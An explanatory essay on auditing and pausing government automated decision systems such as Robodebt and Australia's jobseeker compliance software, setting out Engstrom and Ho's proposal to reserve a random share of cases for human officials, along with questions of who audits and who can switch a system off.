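Auditors can find some errors faster by choosing cases deliberately. For Robodebt, an auditor could have picked 20 people whose earnings had changed sharply during the year and compared the software's averages with their payslips. This would probably have exposed the fault. The auditor would still have needed a random sample to estimate how common false debts were across the scheme.

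### Keeping a random share of cases for people

Engstrom and Ho propose an ongoing comparison they call prospective benchmarking. When an agency introduces an AI tool, it sets aside a random share of future cases for officials to decide without the tool. Random selection should make the two groups of cases similar, so a large difference in results probably comes from the tool.

By contrast, the SSA had evaluated a new way of grouping similar cases by comparing offices that volunteered to try it with offices that refused. The offices that volunteered may have had better managers, so the comparison could not show whether the method worked.

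Suppose an agency decides 100,000 claims a year and reserves 2 per cent of them, or 2,000, for officials. The officials grant 40 per cent of these, while the software grants 37 per cent of the rest. The margin of error on that gap is about 2.2 percentage points, so a difference of three points is probably not due to chance. If officials had obtained payslips for a random 1 per cent of the 681,292 Robodebt reviews, they could have compared about 6,800 cases with the software's averages, and the false debts would have been easy to see.

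The method also lets an agency test a contractor's system without seeing its code, and check whether officials who use a tool are exercising their own judgement, by comparing their decisions with those of officials who do not have it. Officials who continue to decide whole cases also keep the skill to do so.

According to Engstrom and Ho, the only drawback is losing the new system's benefits in the reserved cases. That loss could be large, because at three hours each, the 2,000 claims would take 6,000 hours, a year's work for between three and four full-time staff. Claimants whom the lottery assigns to an official might also wait longer than others. The agency could reduce this unfairness by moving the reserved claims to the front of the officials' queue.

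A difference in grant rates between the two groups does not show which group's decisions are right. Even if the rates are equal, the software could wrongly refuse 500 claims and wrongly grant 500 others. To find such mistakes, the agency could also run the software on the 2,000 reserved claims without showing the officials its results. If the software and the officials disagreed on 200 claims, experienced staff could examine those files.

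Small groups are a problem here too. If 1 per cent of claimants have a rare disease, the reserved group will include about 20 of them, and the margin of error on their grant rate will be about 21 percentage points. The comparison also misses any error that people and software share. The officials in the jobseeker system were not considering the new discretion either, so their decisions would have matched the software's on that point, and only someone who read the amended law could have found the error.

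### Who should audit

Agency staff can check decisions every week, but Engstrom and Ho note that agencies have little incentive to look for failures in their AI and may prefer to advertise its successes. They therefore suggest that Congress or the president could require the comparison, or that courts could reject a system introduced without it. They also considered an oversight board of agency staff, academics and groups such as disability advocates, but concluded that it would take up scarce staff and, without data from the comparison, might know too little about how a system worked in practice.

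Outside auditors are more independent, but they can still rely on what the agency tells them. Robodebt continued for more than two years after the Ombudsman investigated it in 2017. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a former senior official had intentionally misled that investigation, according to Kate Chaney's *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026). Auditors should therefore be able to draw their own samples from an agency's records.

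They also need to examine the system itself. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the Ombudsman was investigating complaints about the aged-care algorithm but not the algorithm itself. An investigation of complaints can show whether an agency treated complainants properly, but it may miss people who did not complain. The department commissioned a technical review of the jobseeker system from the consulting firm Deloitte, which finished it in June 2025. Deloitte found that the system's logic did not match the law or the policy, and could not give assurance that its decisions were sound.

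A sensible division would be for the agency to check the system often and for an outside body to audit it less often, starting from the law, and publish the results. An audit office or ombudsman could do this audit if it had enough technical staff. Neither could normally switch a system off, however, so someone in the agency must be responsible for that.

### Who can switch a system off

In the jobseeker case, that person was clearly the department's secretary, its most senior official, because Australian law treats a computer's decision on social security as the secretary's own. But after the outside lawyers' warning in September 2023, the department took almost six weeks to formally request advice. It received a draft in March 2024, and the secretary paused the cancellations on 4 July. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether the first warning alone should have led to a pause, but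 concluded that the department should have acted soon after receiving the draft.

The system made about 37 of these cancellations a month on average. At that rate, around 350 came after the first warning. Based on the average repayment of A$1,445, an immediate pause would have cost the government about A$500,000, even if all 350 cancellations had been correct. Because the department did not pause the system immediately, people already living below the poverty line bore the risk of losing the payment wrongly.

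An agency could avoid such delays by deciding in advance what will trigger a pause. For example, written advice that a rule is probably unlawful could stop the system within a week unless the head of the agency signed a public statement explaining why it should continue. The trigger could also be a set number of successful appeals about one rule, or a difference between officials' decisions and the software's that is too large to be due to chance.

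Usually only the harmful decisions need to stop. The secretary could pause cancellations without stopping anyone's benefits, but switching off software that grants claims would leave people waiting for money, so the agency would need officials who could take over. Those who had been deciding the reserved cases would be ready to start.

Letting officials override individual results is a weaker remedy, because it helps the person whose assessor notices the mistake but leaves the rule that caused it in use. After a revolt in the Senate, the Australian government agreed to allow overrides in aged-care assessments, but only where a result is "clearly incorrect", according to Kate Chaney.

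A pause also has to cover every part of the system that has the fault. After July 2024 the jobseeker software cancelled another 45 people's payments under a related provision, which the department did not pause until 24 September. In December 2025 the department announced in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) that reductions and cancellations would stay paused until it could show that the process complied with the law.
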